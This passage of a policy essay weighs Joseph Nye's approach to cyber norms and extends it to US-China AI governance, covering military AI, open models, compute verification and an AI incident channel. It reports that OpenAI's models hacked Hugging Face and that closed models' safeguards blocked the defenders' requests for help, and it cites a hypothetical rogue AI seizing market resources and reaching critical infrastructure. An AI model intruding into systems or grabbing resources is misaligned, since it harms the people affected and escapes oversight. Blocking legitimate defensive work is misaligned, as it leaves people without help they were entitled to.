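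On the narrower reading, China has kept the rule while preparing to break it. American officials cannot easily object to the intrusions themselves, because Nye advises the United States to admit that it will keep intruding into foreign networks. It is also unclear why China has held back from using its access. China may fear retaliation or damage to its own economy, or it may not have had a crisis in which to use that access.

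### What the coalitions do, and whether Washington still backs them

Nye wanted democracies to set higher standards among themselves and enforce them through trade. A 2022 Council on Foreign Relations task force that included Nye likewise recommended a "trusted, protected internet coalition". The coalitions that exist are more modest, and none gives its members trade preferences.

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments, coordinates diplomatic responses to internet shutdowns and excessive surveillance. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which has more than 260 members and partners, helps countries write cyber strategies and train incident-response teams. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats gives EU and NATO members expertise and training on disinformation, election interference, and attacks that combine physical and digital means.

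On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave all three, along with 63 other international organisations. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* notes that he gave no separate reasons for leaving the three. He described the 66 collectively as redundant, mismanaged or contrary to American interests, among other faults. The article's author, who helped to launch the Global Forum and later served as its president, criticises the withdrawal mainly because attackers often route their operations through countries with weak defences, so the United States protects itself when it helps those countries. ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, accepts that a government may legitimately reassess its commitments but argues that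 something has to take their place.

The United States has stayed in other cyber bodies. It launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021 and was still one of its five co-chairs in October 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Hosted the 5th Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025). Saudi Arabia joined that year, so the initiative is not limited to democracies. It looks more like Nye's variable geometry, with members that come together around one shared problem.

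Members of the initiative exchange information, rehearse their responses to attacks and draft guidance. In 2025, 67 of the 74 members endorsed advice on securing supply chains, but only five had used the members' portal to ask for help since the previous summit. In their unusually frank joint statement, the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), they admitted that "we are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors". The initiative had 76 members when it met again in October 2026 and broke with its usual practice by publishing no joint statement, as Pérez-Alonso (2026) reports in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*.

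American support is therefore selective. The three bodies that Washington chose to leave include the Freedom Online Coalition, the one of the three closest to Nye's idea of democracies setting standards on free expression and surveillance. The coalition says it will continue without the United States, but Nye presented such coalitions as part of an American strategy and did not plan for Washington to leave them.

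### From expert groups to a permanent UN forum

The universal track has proved more durable. It began in 1998, when Russia called for a UN treaty against electronic and information weapons. The United States rejected the treaty but agreed to a group of government experts, which first met in 2004. Six groups met, each with 15 to 25 members, and each could issue a report only if all its members agreed. Four issued reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

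The 2015 report contains the 11 norms. Three of them are prohibitions. States should not damage critical infrastructure, harm another country's computer emergency response teams (the first responders to cyber incidents), or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The other eight ask states to do something:

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable
- consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard attribution is
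- share information about criminal and terrorist uses of the internet
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from a state under attack
- keep supply chains trustworthy
- encourage people to report software flaws

Most states had no seat in the expert groups. At Russia's suggestion, the UN added a working group open to all members, which reaffirmed the norms in 2021. A second working group met eleven times over four years and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. It added no norms, but it created the UN's first permanent body on the subject, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026.

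The old disputes have continued in the new UN Global Mechanism. Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that itself favours a UN convention on information security. Other states consider the existing norms sufficient and want governments to implement them. Because the Mechanism works by consensus, any state can block a decision, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out. Member states also excluded 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single state could exclude an organisation by objecting, without giving a reason.

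The Mechanism will probably produce results close to the confidence-building measures Nye favoured. Since May 2024 states have had a directory of diplomats and technical experts to contact during an incident, and the Mechanism could turn it into a working crisis channel. A group on threats to critical infrastructure will meet for the first time in the week of 7 December 2026. Meyer would go further and have states review one another's compliance with the norms, as they do on human rights at the UN. At present, a state that endorses the norms every year does not have to explain itself if it plants malware in a rival's power grid.

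In Foreign Affairs, Nye predicted that China and Russia would keep pressing for a treaty and that norms would gradually evolve instead. He has been right about cyberweapons, on which there is still no treaty. The norms have gained a permanent forum and much explanatory detail, but they are still the same 11 as in 2015.

### A treaty on crime

States have nevertheless agreed on one global cyber treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after a process that Russia started. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

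The convention does not refute Nye's objection about verification, because it does not restrict states' weapons. Governments promise to make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into computer systems, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Other governments can see whether a country has passed the laws and whether it answers requests. Nye did not object to such treaties, and he included the Budapest Convention, which also deals with cybercrime, in his grid. But his 2022 statement that "treaties regarding cyberspace may be unworkable" was too sweeping.

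The convention might help with ransomware. A member that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must, on request, refer the case to its own prosecutors. That would put some pressure on a government that shelters a gang, but the government could still prosecute half-heartedly, and it is very unlikely to prosecute its own intelligence officers.

### Compliance or less harm

A common objection is that norms bind only states that would mostly have behaved well anyway, while the others sign up to them and carry on as before. *Geopolitics Keeps Overruling Cyber Norms, So What's the Alternative?* (2022), published by CNAS, another Washington think tank, appeared in the same month as Nye's essay and was milder. It granted that negotiating norms makes governments talk and understand one another better, but urged them to accept the limits of political norms and adapt to a messier reality.

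Nye answers that the aim is to reduce harm rather than achieve perfect compliance, as when neighbours ask a drunken party to turn the music down. The US–China pledge looks better by this standard. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, told MIT Technology Review that the drop in attacks was welcome whatever had caused it, because China's new approach was "much less escalatory". The record on ransomware looks no better, since the coalition that fights it says it is failing. At the UN in July 2026, several delegations called ransomware the most acute and financially damaging cyber threat, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

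Nye's standard, which treats harmful hacking like noise from a neighbour, misses harm that other states can't detect. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, imagined China's leaders telling their hackers to keep stealing whatever was worth stealing, but less obviously. Other states would find that difficult to distinguish from restraint. The standard fits Volt Typhoon even less well, because the group's intrusions have so far done little visible damage. If the group is preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, as Bamber and Shelley report that analysts believe, most of the harm would come at once, when it would be too late to ask for restraint.

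## What the approach implies for governing AI

Nye's cyber essay mentions AI only in passing. He took up the subject in a July 2024 Project Syndicate column, *AI and National Security*, which also ran in the Oman Observer. He wrote it after the annual meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous autumn to hold talks on AI, but Nye reported "little optimism in Aspen" about AI arms control.

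He then recalled three nuclear precedents: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspections of civilian energy programmes, and supplier states' 1978 agreement to restrain sensitive exports. He wrote that these suggested "some paths for AI", despite obvious differences between the technologies, but didn't say which paths. His one firm conclusion from Aspen was that governments need to move faster.

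All three precedents work by controlling materials and equipment, whereas Nye's advice for cyberspace was to protect targets rather than restrict tools. The column doesn't mention his cyber proposals. Extending them to AI is therefore an inference from his work, and he might not have accepted all of it.

### Limits on what AI may do

The closest AI equivalent of a protected target is a decision reserved for people. Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out one use of AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever systems they like. It isn't binding, and neither side can verify the other's compliance. It may well hold anyway, since a leader who handed this decision to a machine would give up some power and risk starting a war by accident.

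Conventional weapons are harder to govern. Nye notes in his column that more than a decade of UN diplomacy had produced no ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has long required a human in the decision-making loop before a weapon fires, but a crew defending against incoming missiles has no time for that. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the link between operators and their devices, so the Ukrainians programmed the devices to decide for themselves when to fire. Nye proposed a human "on the loop", meaning that people would tightly define in code what a weapon can and cannot do. That is more practical than a flat ban, but other states can't see the limits written into a weapon's software, a difficulty Nye had already raised about cyberweapons.

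Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went beyond the nuclear statement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The source is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gave two versions of the agreement in one sentence: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would forbid the Ukrainian devices and perhaps some missile defences, while the second would allow both as long as their use is not considered a major military action.

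China's account gives even less detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military use. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

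Nye's approach of limiting use carries over to AI fairly easily as a set of promises, but it is much harder to tell whether states are keeping them. A blackout is visible, so other states at least know that someone has broken the rule against attacking power grids. Even a precise rule against letting AI choose targets would lack this visibility, because a missile strike looks the same to its victims whether an officer or a program chose the target.

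### Third parties and the dispute over open models

Nye's advice to begin with dangers from third parties fits AI better than it fitted cyberspace, where the Russian government found some of the hackers useful. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would benefit from a terrorist having a contagious virus, which Nye considered one of the most frightening dangers of AI. He warned that a modern equivalent of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked with sarin in 1995, could use AI to develop a virus. He also cited a RAND study that estimated that recreating a virus similar to smallpox could have a marginal cost as low as $100,000, while a complex vaccine could cost over $1 billion.

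Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed much the same starting point to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making such weapons by any method, so the useful part of a new agreement would probably be what governments require of the companies that build AI.

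American and Chinese interests diverge over open models, which anyone can download. A developer can't take back an open model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards. China is courting other countries with open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones, so a strict rule on open models would hurt China more. It would also hurt people defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help responding to the attack. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

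The 1978 nuclear export guidelines, under which rival suppliers limited what they sold to third countries, are a possible model for an AI bargain between the United States and China. The American restrictions on advanced chips are different because they target China itself. A closer counterpart to the 1978 guidelines would have both governments stop their companies from releasing models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Nye did not propose anything this specific. Such a bargain would probably require concessions, as with France in 1977.

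Nye's proposed coalition of democracies with higher standards has fared worse. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, the organization appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others. Nye expected states to form groups around shared standards, but this group seems to have formed mainly around access to AI.

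### What inspectors could count

Nye thought a treaty on cyberweapons would be unverifiable, largely because a program's purpose can depend on its user's intent. Finished AI models pose the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help someone repair or exploit them. Training a model is different because it depends on hardware for computing power, which Nye's column lists with data and engineers as the three resources essential to AI. Companies train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Miller's objection to the nuclear analogy, that cyberspace has no scarce material to control, is therefore much weaker for AI.

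*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how states could check compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, while keeping secrets confidential. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one check would still have to get past the others. The paper finds that states could eventually verify such rules, but they are some way from being able to do so because engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

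Chips also reveal less than uranium does. The number of chips indicates how large a training run could be but gives little indication of its purpose. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, either, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on that access in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

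A trained model is a file that people can copy or steal, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. So states might one day verify a cap on the largest training runs, but they would still face the verification problem Nye described for most of what people do with models afterwards.

### The incident channel of 2026

A channel for reporting incidents avoids much of this difficulty because it imposes no limits. It is also the part of Nye's approach that the United States and China have begun to apply to AI, though neither government has said it took the idea from him.

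Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Tsinghua CISS). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The two leaders still had no formal AI agreement when their Washington summit ended on 25 September, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House published its list of outcomes late that night.

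*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences. The two countries establish a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, set the next exchange for November, and promise "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

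Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also have not said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the leaders met.

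Outside experts had already worked out fuller versions. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, bases his on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. He imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington needing to tell Beijing at once that the drone's actions are unintended. He also mentions a proposal by the US National Security Commission on AI for an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement that Nye admired. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, has pointed to the same model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, start from a more recent precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea.

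| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | A new AI hotline, or existing ones | Agreed notification procedures | A channel, with no published procedures |
| Meaning of "incident" | Examples only | Shared definitions, as a first task | No published definition |
| Advance notice | Possibly for major training runs and new military systems | Not among its four functions | None |
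| Review after an incident | Not discussed | Joint consultation and review | None announced |
| Routine exchanges | A shared habit of using hotlines | Regular exchanges on risks, incidents and domestic rules | A dialogue, with exchanges on testing expected |

The missing definition matters most. Both navies notice when their ships nearly collide, but if an AI system misbehaves inside a company's computers, the company may be the only one that knows, and its own government could hear about it late. Without a threshold, it isn't clear whether Washington would have been obliged to call Beijing when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A rival would also learn something from any warning about what the sender's systems can do, which gives officials a reason to wait until they are sure.

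China's record with such channels is mixed. Beijing and Washington have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. General Mark Milley reportedly used the military link in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that no American attack was coming. But Ruhl writes that China has a history of ignoring these tools in a crisis, as it did in 2023 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful, finding that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that both see as worthwhile. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, when the risk of an incident was high after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

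Of Nye's four reasons for restraint, prudence best supports the channel, because both countries would suffer if one mistook a malfunction for an attack. Coordination also supports it to some extent, because both sides benefit from a common procedure, though they don't rely on it every day as they do on the domain name system.

Reputation is a less reliable incentive. Roytburg notes that Xi's talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. But a government earns that credit when it announces a channel, and outsiders would seldom find out if it later kept quiet about an incident. Domestic pressure has come from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who both asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting. Trump, however, wrote on the day he received Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation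 could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The kind of thaw that Bahney and colleagues found missing in 2021 may now have begun. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit more for working groups that might keep disputes from escalating than for any breakthrough. But a thaw that depends on two leaders could end quickly.

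### Arms control, norms or neither

Few people object to a telephone line. The serious disagreement is over whether states should go on to limit the technology itself.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued that the United States and China should try to limit the dangers of AI together. They thought AI differed from nuclear weapons because private companies are building it and it spreads as software, but they drew on the Cold War as evidence that rivals can limit a shared danger while they compete. They wanted the American and Chinese presidents to begin with private talks, and eventually wanted an international agency comparable to the one that inspects nuclear plants.

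Writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued in 2024 for norms rather than attempts to lock down AI development. AI's wide range of uses is a good reason to agree with them. Nye's column mentions AI that can summarise cancer research and predict how proteins fold, and a limit on training could hold back such work as well as dangerous work. But norms between states address what governments intend. No government ordered OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face, so a promise by governments not to attack companies would not have prevented it. To help prevent such accidents, a norm would have to cover how developers build, test and contain their systems.

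Dodge and Hochberg went further in July 2026 and called AI arms control a mistake. The Soviet Union's cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention lends that view some support, since a country that honoured a similar limit on AI could fall behind a rival that cheated. Bessent's position in November was close to theirs. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, although he saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of major military operations.

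The Soviet example is a strong argument against limits on AI development that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against limits that inspectors could check. Its force therefore depends largely on whether the methods Baker and colleagues describe can be made to work. Those who reject arms control also have to show that a lead in AI makes the leader safer. A lead may protect the leader from a rival's AI, but it offers no protection if the leader loses control of its own.

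Nye's approach is closest to the Bulletin's, though it doesn't rule out Kissinger and Allison's. He thought binding rules could develop from voluntary ones, and he seems to have taken inspections more seriously for AI than for code.

### Whether there is time

Nye's approach also depends on learning, which took about two decades in the nuclear case. In the 2024 column he reported estimates that machines much smarter than humans are "a few years to a few decades" away. If the shorter estimates are right, norms that take 20 years to mature will arrive too late. Ruhl warned the same year that measures designed around current systems would stay relevant for a few months at most.

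Diplomacy on AI has also lost progress from one administration to the next. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, yet in September 2026 China's commerce ministry described the talks in New York as the countries' first AI dialogue. The officials in New York were apparently starting again rather than building on anything their predecessors had learned about one another.

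The best reply is that narrow steps needn't take two decades. The superpowers set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis and signed the test ban the same summer. In 2026 the two governments announced an alert system six days after Bessent proposed one. But they moved that fast partly because they had left the hard questions open, and eight weeks later they still hadn't published the answers.

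The nuclear example also includes a crisis that frightened both leaders but did little physical damage. Governments cannot count on learning as much from an AI crisis. A small one might lead them to the wrong lesson if the systems have changed by the time governments respond, and a large one might leave too little time to respond at all. In Ruhl's second scenario, an AI from a third country's laboratory begins to accumulate resources on the stock markets and tries to reach critical infrastructure. The two governments have perhaps minutes to act together, so they would need to have agreed beforehand who would take the call.

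Speed also affects which rules are worth having. A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, but no inspector can confirm that a state obeys it. Inspectors might be able to check a cap on computing power, but somebody would have to keep revising it as training methods improve. The rules about conduct that Nye prefers therefore go out of date more slowly, an advantage he didn't claim for them. Technical limits like that cap would still need an institution that can change them within months, and the US–China dialogue has no announced power to do that. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the dialogue's details in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
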